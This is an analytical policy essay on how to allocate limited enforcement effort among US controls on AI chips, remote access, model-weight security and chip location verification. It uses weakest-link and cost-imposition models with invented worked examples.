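# Strengthening the Weakest AI Control or Adding New Ones: Where Limited Enforcement and Policy Effort Does Most Good

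## The controls, and the difference between repairing one and adding one

Since October 2022 the United States has limited the advanced computing chips that companies may sell to China, because AI developers need those chips to build and run their most capable systems. The limits do not block all access to the chips. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, naming three ways around them on 3 December 2026: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and using the chips remotely. Stealing a finished AI model is another way to get ahead, and export officials can do little about it.

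A Commerce Department official may have money for a few more investigators, a legislator may have room for one more clause in the annual defence bill, and the head of security at an AI laboratory may have a handful of engineers. Each must decide how to use those limited resources. Broadly, they could go to four areas: licences and policing for chips, rules on rented chips, protection of trained models, and mechanisms inside the chips themselves. In each area, the choice is between improving an existing control and building a new one. The resources are only partly interchangeable, since a laboratory's engineer cannot inspect a warehouse in Malaysia. Political attention is easier to redirect, and the options do compete for it in Congress.

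### The four controls

The oldest control covers chips as physical goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the US export rules. An exporter needs an export licence from BIS to ship a listed chip to a restricted destination. Each licence permits a particular sale, often with conditions on what the buyer may do afterwards. BIS can make licences nearly impossible or fairly easy to get. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes how, in January 2026, BIS moved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation older than the company's Blackwell line, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

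Licences don't stop people who ignore them, so BIS also investigates. Much of that work is identifying the real buyer. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the case of Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, whose customer turned out to be an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on BIS's blacklist. Cadence pleaded guilty and faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures. With chips, the usual worry is diversion, which is when a legally exported chip ends up in a place or with a user that the licence or rule forbids.

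BIS sorts chips largely by speed, measured as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. To add up different kinds of chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. The conversion is rough. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and much more memory, so by TPP it counts as one H100-equivalent even though it runs large models faster.

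A company can also use chips it doesn't have through remote access, which means using them over a network, usually by renting capacity from a cloud provider. The rules on rented chips don't cover typing questions into someone else's finished model. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the threshold, which is about 760 H100s by the arithmetic above. BIS is formally responsible for this control, but exporters and data-centre operators do most of the checking because they know the customers.

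Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. The laboratory that trained the model stores them in files, limits which staff and machines can read those files, and watches for attempts to copy them. The government's formal role has shrunk. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, as part of a package known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The agency never enforced the package, and the November 2026 rule removed the category for weights along with most of the rest. The removal may matter less than it sounds, because a licence requirement restrains owners who want to send weights abroad but does little to stop a spy from copying them.

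The last option is the hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in a chip, its firmware or its enclosure that helps verify or limit where or how someone uses the chip. Location verification is the version closest to use. Nvidia already has software for it, and *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require "neoclouds" (cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. A bill called the Chip Security Act would legally require checks of this general kind. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to include it in the defence bill with two other chip measures. Senator Tim Scott had held out longest, but *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relays Politico's report that he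 now supports the measures.

| Option | Target | Operator | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences and enforcement | Sale and diversion of physical chips | BIS | In force |
| Remote access rules | Large-scale renting of chips by firms from China and other embargoed countries | BIS, through exporters and data-centre operators | Interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026; public comment open until 19 January 2027 |
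| Weight security | Theft of trained models | AI laboratories | No dedicated export control; the company's own responsibility |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Where chips are after sale, and potentially how people use them | Chipmakers, with BIS as the likely user of the data | Voluntary or contractual; Chip Security Act pending |

### How chips, weights and access combine

A working AI system needs both weights and chips to run them on. A rival can get the weights by training a model, stealing one, or downloading one that its maker has published. It can own the chips or rent them. Weights and chips are therefore complements, while owning and renting are substitutes, and most of the argument about priorities depends on that distinction.

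Training a frontier model ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months. Weights are worth stealing because the thief skips that step, but the thief still needs chips to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least thirteen chips. Two standard eight-chip servers would be enough, and no export control will keep two servers away from a determined government. Running the same model for millions of users, or as thousands of software agents working in parallel, takes far more chips. Chip controls therefore limit how much a rival can do with stolen weights, but do very little to stop it from using them at all. For some dangers, such as help with a weapon design or one well-chosen cyberattack, a few copies might be enough.

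Limits on chips also work at two points, since a developer needs chips both to train a model and to run it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the full text of the November rule, justifies the new licence requirement on both grounds. Weight protection works only at the training stage, where it keeps a rival from skipping the training but does not stop one that can train a good model itself.

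A location check built into a chip doesn't detect whether a developer is renting access to it remotely instead of owning it. Scott told the hearing of reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Even a perfect check would find those chips at the locations listed in their paperwork.

### Strengthening and adding

Each of the four options is what policy analysts call a control layer, a distinct set of rules or safeguards that an adversary must get past or go around. Strengthening a layer means making an existing control work better, for example through more investigators at BIS, faster licence decisions, or better-trained monitoring staff at a laboratory. BIS's request for $215 million more for the 2027 fiscal year, most visibly for a larger enforcement team, is an example. Adding a layer means creating a control with its own authority,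 technology, or point of intervention, the moment when somebody can catch or stop the adversary.

The distinction between strengthening a control and adding one seems useful, although several actual proposals don't fit neatly into either category. A strengthened control can produce results as soon as new staff are trained, but it keeps any flaws in the original design. An added control may cover activity that no existing control covers, but someone must first draft it, build it and defend it in court.

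Location verification could count as either a new control or a repair to existing export enforcement. It resembles an addition because it has its own technology, operates long after the sale, and is the subject of a statute Congress is writing. But it does not stop a chip from working. Nvidia has stressed that its software is not a kill switch, and the experts in Tang and Tran's working group valued location signals mainly for narrowing down where enforcers should look, which would make existing enforcement more effective. The bill leaves both possibilities open. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which allows a "chip security mechanism" to be software, firmware, hardware or a periodic on-site audit. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's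 Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip. If the Commerce Department chose inspections, the Act would mostly expand what export enforcers already do, whereas location signals would add a new control.

The rule on rented chips is harder to classify. BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls", and there is a fair case for that, since the same agency issues the same kind of licence and the licence still attaches to the chip. Even before November, the H200 licences for China required buyers to disclose their prospective remote users, so chip licensing had already begun to address cloud use. But BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export rules, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing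 Capabilities* (2026). Now a data centre that received its chips lawfully may need a licence when it takes on a large Chinese customer, although nothing has crossed a border. That is a new point of intervention, so the remote access requirement is an addition by the definition above. The same document also makes a familiar kind of repair by extending ordinary chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusual risk of diversion.

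Whether a control is repaired or new matters to lawyers, but it doesn't help an official decide where to assign ten people next year. Companies that made some of these rental deals may have broken the law if the older rules already covered them, but probably did not if the control is new. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's assertions about the earlier deals as "significant but contestable". Congress has had a similar dispute over the Remote Access Security Act, a House-passed bill that would extend export-control authority to cloud services. Tang and Tran note that the House committee on competition with China presented the bill as a mere clarification.

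A whistleblower reward is hard to classify as either a repair or an addition. Suppose Congress let BIS pay informants a share of the fines that their tips produce, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for securities fraud. The scheme would need its own legal authority, which suggests an addition. But the reward wouldn't intercept chips itself. If an accountant at a server reseller reported a false customer, existing investigators and prosecutors would still have to act on the tip. The reward might also hinder smuggling without producing any tips, because a smuggler who has to trust six people would have to worry that any of them might inform, or pay them more.

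### What to ask in place of the label

These cases are better sorted by what each measure does than by whether it repairs a control or adds one. A measure may close a route, so that a rival can no longer get capability that way. It may lengthen a route, adding cost, delay or risk while leaving it open. Or it may help another control to work.

The same measure can nearly close a route for one actor and only lengthen it for another. For a Chinese company that rents chips openly, under its own name and in large volume, the November rule comes close to closing the route unless BIS grants a licence. For one that rents through shell companies, or in many small pieces that each stay under the threshold, the rule lengthens the route, because somebody must find and pay the intermediaries. A customer whose route is closed may also look for another. Tang and Tran thought it plausible that tighter cloud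 rules would push some firms back towards buying hardware, putting more pressure on smuggling channels. Weight security mostly lengthens the route. A laboratory can make theft slower and more expensive for a capable intelligence service, but it cannot confidently promise to prevent it.

Location checks and whistleblower rewards belong mainly under the third question, and their value depends on the capacity to act on the information they provide. As a hypothetical example, suppose 2,000 foreign data centres hold controlled chips, 40 of them hold diverted ones, and BIS can inspect 100 sites a year. Random inspections would find two of the 40 on average. If a location signal flagged 200 sites, including 30 of the 40, then 100 inspections of flagged sites would find 15 on average. With capacity for only ten inspections, the signal would raise the expected number found from 0.2 to 1.5. With no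 inspectors, BIS would have a list of 200 suspect sites but could not check any of them.

Extra inspectors are also worth more when BIS has the signal. Doubling the inspectors, from 100 visits to 200, finds two more sites if BIS chooses at random and fifteen more if it has the signal. So the value of another inspector, or of the signal, can't be estimated without knowing how much of the other BIS will have.

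## The weakest-link rule and the conditions under which it holds

On 12 January 2026, Representative Mike Lawler of New York asked the House to pass the Remote Access Security Act, the bill on cloud services, saying that export controls are "only as strong as the weakest link" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). He had used the same line the previous April. *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously* (2025), from his office, explains that the United States had blocked physical exports of sensitive chips but left the same chips accessible through the cloud. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

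The phrase implies that the next resources should go to the control that is easiest to defeat, because the adversary will target it. Nobody in the debate spelled out the argument for this weakest-link rule, but it needs four premises.

1. The adversary knows which route is cheapest.
2. It can switch to that route freely.
3. It can meet its whole need there.
4. The defender can identify that route and fix it.

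If all four conditions are true, the rule is right, and money spent only on some other route is wasted. If any of them is false, the rule may still pick the right control, but somebody has to check whether it does.

### Alternative routes

Renting chips, smuggling them and making them in China are alternative routes, meaning that the adversary needs only one of them. What it pays for a unit of computing is therefore the lowest of the route costs:

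C = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

In an invented example, a unit of computing costs the adversary 10 if it rents, 14 if it smuggles and 30 if it uses domestic chips. These costs include delay and the risk of getting caught, converted into money. The adversary rents because that costs least.

| Defender's action | Cheapest route left | Adversary pays | Gain to defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Renting | 10 | 0 |
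| Close renting | Smuggling | 14 | 4 |
| Close smuggling | Renting | 10 | 0 |
| Close both | Domestic chips | 30 | 20 |

Closing the rental route gains at most 4, because the adversary can smuggle instead at a cost of 14. A partial repair that raises the cost of renting to 14 therefore gains as much as a perfect one.

The value of closing the smuggling route depends on whether renting is still open. Closing it gains nothing while renting is open and 16 once renting is closed. A budget office that scored the two proposals separately would give 4 to closing the rental route and 0 to closing the smuggling route, and would miss 16 of the 20 they produce together.

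The same arithmetic shows that a leaking control can still be worth having. If the adversary could buy chips for 8 before any controls, then controls with two open leaks have raised its cost to 10. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, made a similar argument in the January debate, saying that the earlier controls must have been working because China and Russia had worked so hard to get around them. Evasion shows that a control is an obstacle but not how large an obstacle, and in this example the controls add only 2 to the adversary's cost. Licensing can also undo the gain. If BIS approved sales of H200s that cost the buyer 9 in all, any buyer content with H200s would stop renting, and closing the rental route would not affect that buyer.

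### Dividing a limited budget

The weakest-link rule identifies where to spend first but not when to stop. The political scientist Robert Powell studied this problem for terrorism rather than smuggling. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses how a defender should divide scarce resources among several sites when the attacker chooses its target strategically. In Powell's follow-up, *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, the defender must commit its resources before the attacker decides where to strike, and its best strategy is to "minmax" the attacker, which means making the attacker's best remaining option as poor as possible. The defender spends on the most attractive target until that target is no more attractive than the next one, then on both until they match a third, and so on.

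In the three-route example, suppose the defender has $10 million and must spend $1 million to raise the adversary's cost of either renting or smuggling by one unit. If the defender spends everything on renting, the adversary switches to smuggling and pays 14. If it splits the money equally, renting rises to 15 and smuggling to 19, so the adversary rents and pays 15. The best division is $7 million for renting and $3 million for smuggling, which brings both to 17. The weakest-link rule correctly directs the first $4 million to renting. After that, the two routes are equally weak, so the defender must strengthen both, and raising the adversary's lowest cost by another unit takes $2 million instead of $1 million.

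Economists usually put the advice in terms of marginal returns, the extra protection from the next unit of money or effort. A defender should move money from targets with low marginal returns to targets with high ones until the returns are equal. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker‐Defender Game with Budget Constraints* analyzes a game in which an attacker and a defender each divide a limited budget among many targets, and finds that the defender's marginal effects are equal across targets in equilibrium.

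That test can mislead when routes are interchangeable. Once renting and smuggling both cost 14, spending an extra million on the programme against just one of them gains nothing, but splitting the million between the two programmes gains half a unit. An official who checked each programme separately would wrongly conclude that more spending on either was useless.

Some targets are also worth more than others, as a laboratory's best model is worth more than last year's. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) solves a case with two sites. If R is the budget and A is the loss at the second site relative to the first, the defender minimises its worst expected loss by giving the first site (R − log A)/2. With a budget of 10 and equal losses, each site gets 5. If the second site is worth about 7.4 times as much, the split moves only to 4 and 6. The exact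 numbers depend on how quickly spending reduces risk in that model, but the result suggests that putting the whole budget into the most valuable target can be a mistake.

Powell also considered spending that protects every site at once, such as border defence or intelligence. The equivalent here might be a team that identifies the real customers behind shell companies, since both renters and smugglers use them. If such a team raised the cost of both routes by 3, the adversary would pay 13 instead of 10. If a customs programme instead raised the cost of smuggling by 10, the adversary could still rent for 10.

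The number of routes matters as well as the cost of each. In the basic game of *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026), the defender succeeds only if it commits more than the attacker at every one of n points. The attacker's relative strength is nY/X, where Y is the attacker's budget and X the defender's. If the number of routes rises from three to four, the defender needs a third more money to keep that ratio the same.

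### Successive barriers

"Weakest link" is a slightly confusing phrase here because the links of a chain follow one another, which may suggest a series of checks that a smuggler must pass. A chain fails when any single link breaks, whereas a smuggler who gets past one check still has to face the next.

Suppose the smuggler must get a false customer past the seller, a shipment past customs, and a hidden server room past an inspector. These are successive barriers, safeguards on one route that the adversary must defeat one after another. If the chances of getting past them are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the chance of getting past all three is their product:

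P = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09

Here the defender has no special reason to strengthen the weakest barrier. Halving the chance of getting past the seller, customs or the inspection lowers the total to 0.045, and so does adding a fourth barrier that stops half of those who reach it, so the choice depends on cost. If halving the chance costs $5 million at the seller, $2 million at customs and $3 million through a new barrier, the defender should spend on customs, even though the seller's check is by far the weakest of the three existing barriers.

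But halving a large chance takes more work than halving a small one. If improvements are measured in percentage points, the defender may even do better by strengthening the strongest barrier. Cutting the chance at the seller from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the total only to 0.08, while cutting the chance at the inspection from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it to 0.045. The inspection is therefore the better choice if a ten-point cut takes the same effort at every barrier. Usually it doesn't. A seller who asks no questions can probably start asking a few with little effort, while an inspection that already catches four in five is hard to improve. Strengthening a weak barrier is often a better use of effort for that reason, but the defender still has to check how much effort each improvement would take.

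Multiplying is correct only if each figure is the chance of passing that barrier for someone who has already passed the earlier ones. If the same forged papers can satisfy both the seller and customs, the second check adds little. At the extreme, anyone who can get past the inspector can get past everybody else too. The overall chance is then 0.2, the chance of passing the inspector, and slightly improving the seller's or customs' checks does not reduce it.

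In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) named the two extremes while studying public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed. Economists had generally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer added the weakest-link case, in which it equals the smallest contribution, and the best-shot case, in which it equals the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these two cases with city walls. If attackers can choose where to strike along a single wall, its lowest point decides the outcome. If there are several walls, one inside another, only the highest matters. Varian notes that many real systems are mixtures.

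Chip controls are such a mixture, with successive barriers on each route and a choice between routes. Suppose smuggled chips cost 7 to buy and ship, half the shipments get through, and the smuggler recovers nothing from the rest. Each delivered unit then costs 7/0.5, which is the 14 of the earlier example. Better customs work that let only a quarter through would raise this to 28. That would add 14 to the evader's lowest cost if renting were closed, but nothing if renting were open at 10, because renting was already cheaper than smuggling.

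### What the adversary knows and where it can go

A company that wants to rent chips can ask several cloud firms for a price, so it probably knows fairly well what renting costs. Smuggling prices are harder to compare, and a buyer may not discover for months that a supplier is a fraud. If some buyers wrongly think that smuggling is cheapest, a crackdown on it can save the adversary money. Suppose a fifth of buyers make this mistake and pay 14, while the rest rent and pay 10, for an average of 10.8. If the crackdown leads the mistaken buyers to switch to renting, the average will fall to 10.

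The defender can also give the cheapest route away. Another paper by Powell (2007), *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers a defender who knows better than the attacker which sites are vulnerable. Heavy spending on a vulnerable site protects it, but may also reveal the vulnerability. I doubt this was much of an argument against Lawler's bill, 

since customers for rented chips could already see that the route was open. It is a better argument against publishing a list of the ports where BIS has no staff.

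Free switching is the premise that varies most from one adversary to another. British card fraudsters switched quickly. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) reports that after UK banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, while fraud at overseas cash machines and in purchases without the card present rose steeply. The banks had expected some displacement, meaning the adversary's move to another route after one gets harder, but not its speed. A company that has built a data centre around smuggled chips cannot switch as easily as a card thief, who can change methods in an afternoon, because its staff, software and buildings are tied to those chips.

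Suppose switching to rented chips would cost that company 7 per unit, on top of the rent of 10. Smuggling costs 14, so the company will keep smuggling until that cost rises above 17. A crackdown on smuggling can then raise its costs by up to 3 per unit, even though renting is unrestricted and cheaper before the switching cost.

Some users can't use every route. A weapons laboratory may refuse to put its data on a foreign company's servers at any price, which leaves it with smuggled chips at 14 or domestic ones at 30. Closing the rental route doesn't affect that laboratory, but closing the smuggling route raises its cost by 16. For a start-up with no smuggling contacts, renting may be the only affordable route. The weakest link therefore depends on the user, and a defender who worries mainly about the military should identify the military's cheapest route.

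The last assumption about the adversary is that the cheapest route can supply everything it wants. If foreign data centres run out of chips to rent, the adversary has to get the rest through a more expensive route, and tightening controls on that route becomes useful even if controls on renting stay the same. The adversary's total cost then matters as well as the cheapest price, and the ranking of options can change.

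### Which route is the weakest?

People use "weakest" for the route that has leaked most, the route that is cheapest to defeat, and the route that is cheapest to fix. These can be three different routes, as in another set of invented figures:

| Route | Share of the adversary's computing last year | Adversary's cost per unit | Defender's cost of raising that by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | 30% | 10 | $6 million |
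| Smuggling | 50% | 14 | $4 million |
| Domestic chips | 20% | 30 | $1 million |

Smuggling has accounted for the most leakage, controls on renting are the cheapest for an adversary to defeat, and the domestic route is the cheapest to fix. The weakest-link rule ranks controls by the adversary's cost, so renting comes first. By that reasoning, a million dollars spent on the domestic route would make that route more expensive, but the adversary could still rent for less.

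But if the rule's premises held, every buyer would rent, and the table would show different shares. When the route with the most leakage isn't the cheapest, some buyers must be mistaken, unable to switch or short of rental capacity, and the defender should find out which before applying the rule. The shares may also be wrong, because officials count only the leaks they find. If all the investigators work on smuggling, smuggling will look like the biggest leak.

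Lawler offered a different kind of evidence, which was that the law didn't cover remote access. A gap in the law is a good reason to suspect an easy route, but it doesn't establish how hard the route is to use. Stealing from a well-guarded laboratory, for example, is hard even where no export rule applies.

### Waiting to see what fails

A defender that doesn't know which route is weakest can wait to see which one the adversary uses. Böhme and Moore modelled this with a defender that faces 25 possible attacks and knows the price of blocking each, but can only estimate what each would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and, in each round, uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable. The asset is worth $1 million, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

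With no uncertainty, the defender blocks the 11 cheapest attacks at the start and suffers no attacks. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can invest only once blocks 12 and suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who can add defences later starts by blocking 9 and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but earns a better return on security spending (52.8% against 31.2%) because it avoids paying for defences against attacks that never come. At a higher level of uncertainty, the defender who can invest only once blocks nothing, while the one who can add defences later starts by blocking 7 and suffers attacks in 15.7% of rounds.

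So a visible leak isn't proof of negligence. But this result depends on assumptions that only partly hold for controls on chips and AI models. The defender loses only 2.5% of the asset in each attack, so it can survive a few while learning where it is weak. It also sees every attack and can respond in the next round. Renting under a company's own name fits these assumptions fairly well, because there are contracts and invoices to find, and cutting off a customer stops further use. Theft of model weights fits them very poorly, because the thief may leave no trace and the laboratory can't get the weights back. A laboratory that waits for an attack to reveal its weakest safeguard may lose the weights in that attack.

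Böhme and Moore add two qualifications. First, if defences need large up-front investments, moderate uncertainty calls for more early protection than it otherwise would. Second, the defender in their model counts only its own losses, so waiting may be sensible for a laboratory on that basis but leave much larger losses to everyone else.

### When somebody else has to fix it

All these examples assume one defender with one budget. Real controls belong to BIS, cloud companies, chipmakers and laboratories, and the owner of the weakest one may have little interest in strengthening it. In Varian's paper on this problem, each party chooses and pays for its own effort and receives some benefit if the system holds. In the weakest-link case, no party gains by exceeding the effort of the least careful one, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone.

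Suppose a laboratory keeps copies of its weights on its own network and with a cloud host, and a thief needs only one copy. Let the chance of keeping the weights safe be 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the lower of the two parties' efforts. Each unit of effort costs the party making it 1. Safety is worth 20 to the laboratory and 2 to the host. The laboratory would prefer a 95% chance of safety, but the host will make only enough effort for a 50% chance, so any effort by the laboratory beyond the host's level is wasted. If the two chose their efforts to maximize their combined net benefit, the chance of safety would be about 91%.

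In Varian's model, safety tends to fall as the number of parties grows. If the parties value safety equally but differ in their costs, the one with the highest cost determines the outcome, and a larger group is more likely to include a party with a higher cost. Even willing parties may do nothing, because that is each one's best response if it expects the others to do nothing. Varian finds that this last problem disappears when the parties act in turn and can see what the others have done.

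Ordinary free riding is less of a concern under the weakest-link rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the different rules with experimental subjects and found, as theory predicted, the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. A party can't rely on its neighbour's effort when its own failure is enough to make both fail. The problem in the example is that the host has little to lose.

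One remedy is for the laboratory to pay the host. Going from 50% to 91% is worth about 8 to the laboratory, and the extra effort costs the two of them about 3.4 together, so both can gain from a deal. This works when the parties have a contract, but it is less promising when the weak party is an unknown server reseller who profits from the leak. For such cases, Varian considers legal liability. He finds that making one party pay for every failure doesn't generally work, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to take care. A negligence rule can do better. A court or regulator sets a standard of care, and a party that falls short of it pays for the failure.

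Competition between defenders can also lead them to spend too much. Deck, Foster and Song (2012), in *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent*, consider an attacker who observes two targets and strikes one. If the targets have different owners, each owner spends to avoid being the weaker, and the race uses up much of the value they are protecting. An alliance leaves the owners better off, even though a successful attack is, in theory, more likely. Two AI laboratories with similar models could end up in such a race, each spending to divert a thief to the other, even though the country would lose a model whichever laboratory the thief robbed.

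Even after a government agrees on which route is weak, it can take a long time to fix it. The House took up an earlier Remote Access Security Act on 9 September 2024 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2024). The bill still wasn't law after the January 2026 vote, and in June Lawler proposed adding the text to a larger bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The restriction that finally took effect was BIS's own rule of November 2026, more than two years after the first House debate.

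With delays like that, the best order for starting repairs may not be weakest first. Suppose closing the rental route takes 24 months and closing the smuggling route takes 18. A defender who starts on both at once raises the adversary's cost from 10 to 30 after two years. A defender who follows the weakest-link rule literally, and starts on smuggling only when it has become the weakest route, raises the cost to 14 after two years and doesn't reach 30 until month 42.

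## Cost imposition and the different ranking it gives

The weakest-link rule assumes that the cheapest route can supply everything the adversary wants, which apparently isn't true for AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Roughly 36% of that is rented abroad and 32% comes from Chinese-made chips, with the rest split about evenly between legal imports and smuggling. The range is wide (1.8 to 4.8 million), but the estimates would have to be enormously wrong for a single route to supply everything.

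If the adversary is using every route at once, making any of them more expensive costs it something. Cost imposition is the aim of making capability dearer, slower or scarcer for the adversary, without expecting to stop every leak. Its measure is

R = ΔC / S

where ΔC is the rise in the adversary's total cost, including the value of delays and of chips it never gets, and S is what the defender spends. The weakest-link rule looks at the lowest price, while cost imposition looks at the whole bill.

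### Battleships and burglars

Cost imposition comes from defence planning. In the 1980s the US Defense Department adopted "competitive strategies", which set lasting American strengths against lasting Soviet weaknesses so that Moscow would compete inefficiently. *Cost-Imposing Strategies* (Mahnken, 2014) classes cost imposition as one of these strategies. *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (Ekman, 2014) describes the goal as a "hardship differential", meaning that the rival's response hurts the rival more than the competition hurts the country that started it.

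Ekman also shows how hard it is to count the costs on each side. Before 1914, Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a new type of battleship that forced other navies to redesign their fleets. Some historians credit Britain with imposing heavy costs on Germany this way, but Britain had the largest fleet of the old type. It retired 150 ships and paid up to 30% more for the new ones, and at least one assessment found that the two countries had put equivalent resources into the race.

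*Development and Analysis of Military Cost-Imposing Actions* (2024) sets out a more systematic approach. The defender acts first, and the analyst estimates what the adversary must then spend over a long period to stay as effective as before.

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a potential offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance of getting caught times the penalty. A smuggler with a 10% chance of losing 40 per unit needs an extra 4 per unit to make the trade worthwhile. Enforcement can therefore add 4 per unit to the cost of smuggling even if nine shipments in ten still get through. A 5% chance of losing 80 would add the same amount and might need fewer investigators, but only if a court could collect the penalty from a smuggler in Shenzhen.

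### The three routes with limited capacity

In a variant of the earlier example, prices are the same, but the adversary needs 100 units, and only 40 are available to rent and 40 from smugglers.

| Route | Units | Price per unit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Smuggling | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Domestic chips | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Total | 100 | | 1,560 |

If the defender raises the cost of smuggling by 4, the adversary can't avoid the increase by renting more, because it already rents everything available. It pays 4 more for each of the 40 units it smuggles, which adds 160 to its total cost. Raising the cost of renting by 4 also adds 160. The two measures are therefore equally good here, whereas the smuggling crackdown had no value under the weakest-link rule.

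| Defender's action | Adversary's bill if domestic chips fill the gap | Added cost | Units it gets if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise smuggling cost by 4 | 1,720 | 160 | 100 |
| Raise rental cost by 4 | 1,720 | 160 | 100 |
| Close smuggling | 2,200 | 640 | 60 |
| Close renting | 2,360 | 800 | 60 |
| Close both | 3,000 | 1,440 | 20 |

Closing the rental route adds 800 to the adversary's costs, because the adversary must replace 40 units that cost 10 each with 40 that cost 30 each. Closing both routes adds 1,440, which is the sum of the increases from closing each alone, so a budget office could now score the two proposals separately.

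If domestic producers can't expand, closing the rental route leaves the adversary with 60 units and cuts its bill to 1,160. Counting only spending would make this a gain for the adversary, so the 40 lost units have to count as well. The adversary was already paying 30 for its most expensive units, so a unit is worth at least 30 to it. Losing 40 units that cost 10 each is therefore a net loss of at least 20 per unit, or 800 in total.

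The ranking also depends on what each measure costs the defender. At the last section's invented rates ($6 million, $4 million and $1 million to raise a route's cost by one), a million dollars adds about 7 to the adversary's bill if the defender spends it against renting, 10 against smuggling and 20 against domestic chips. The weakest-link rule ranks the three routes in the opposite order.

Spending on the domestic route, for example on stricter controls on chipmaking equipment or memory, also makes the other controls more valuable. Each increase of 1 in the price of domestic chips adds 40 to the value of closing either of the other routes.

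### When each view applies

If the rental market grows to 100 units, the adversary can rent everything it needs, and the weakest-link result returns. When the market is smaller and the adversary uses both routes, a small price rise costs it more on the route that supplies more units. If it rents 80 units and smuggles 20, adding 4 per unit to the cost of renting costs it 320, while adding 4 per unit to the cost of smuggling costs it 80.

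A route's capacity changes over time. A smuggling network probably can't double in a month, but it might in two years, and foreign data centres can add chips as fast as they can buy them. Cost imposition is therefore likely to be the better guide for the next year, while the weakest-link rule is likely to be better over a longer period, when the cheap routes have time to grow.

Slow switching has much the same effect as limited capacity, but some buyers switch quickly. Tom's Hardware reported that some companies turned to the black market when China held up H200s at the border.

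The adversary's target may matter most. A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. Suppose there are two independent ways to steal them, with a 50% and a 10% chance of success over a year, so the chance that at least one works is 55%. Closing the harder way lowers that only to 50%, while closing the easier one lowers it to 10%, so the weakest-link rule is nearly right for weights. (A rival that fails at both may still gain some of the model's capabilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs.) Chips are different because quantity matters. If two smuggling rings each deliver 1,000 chips, breaking up either one denies the adversary 1,000 chips.

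Training a large model is an intermediate case. A developer that has 100 units and needs 70 of them working together can lose up to 30 and still do the run as planned.

### Chinese chips as the fallback

When the defender closes another route, the adversary can switch to domestic chips, so their price limits how much extra money the closure can make it spend. Domestic capacity determines whether the adversary can buy these replacements or must go without. Huawei supplies most of this capacity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026. Together they amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year. The newest model, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

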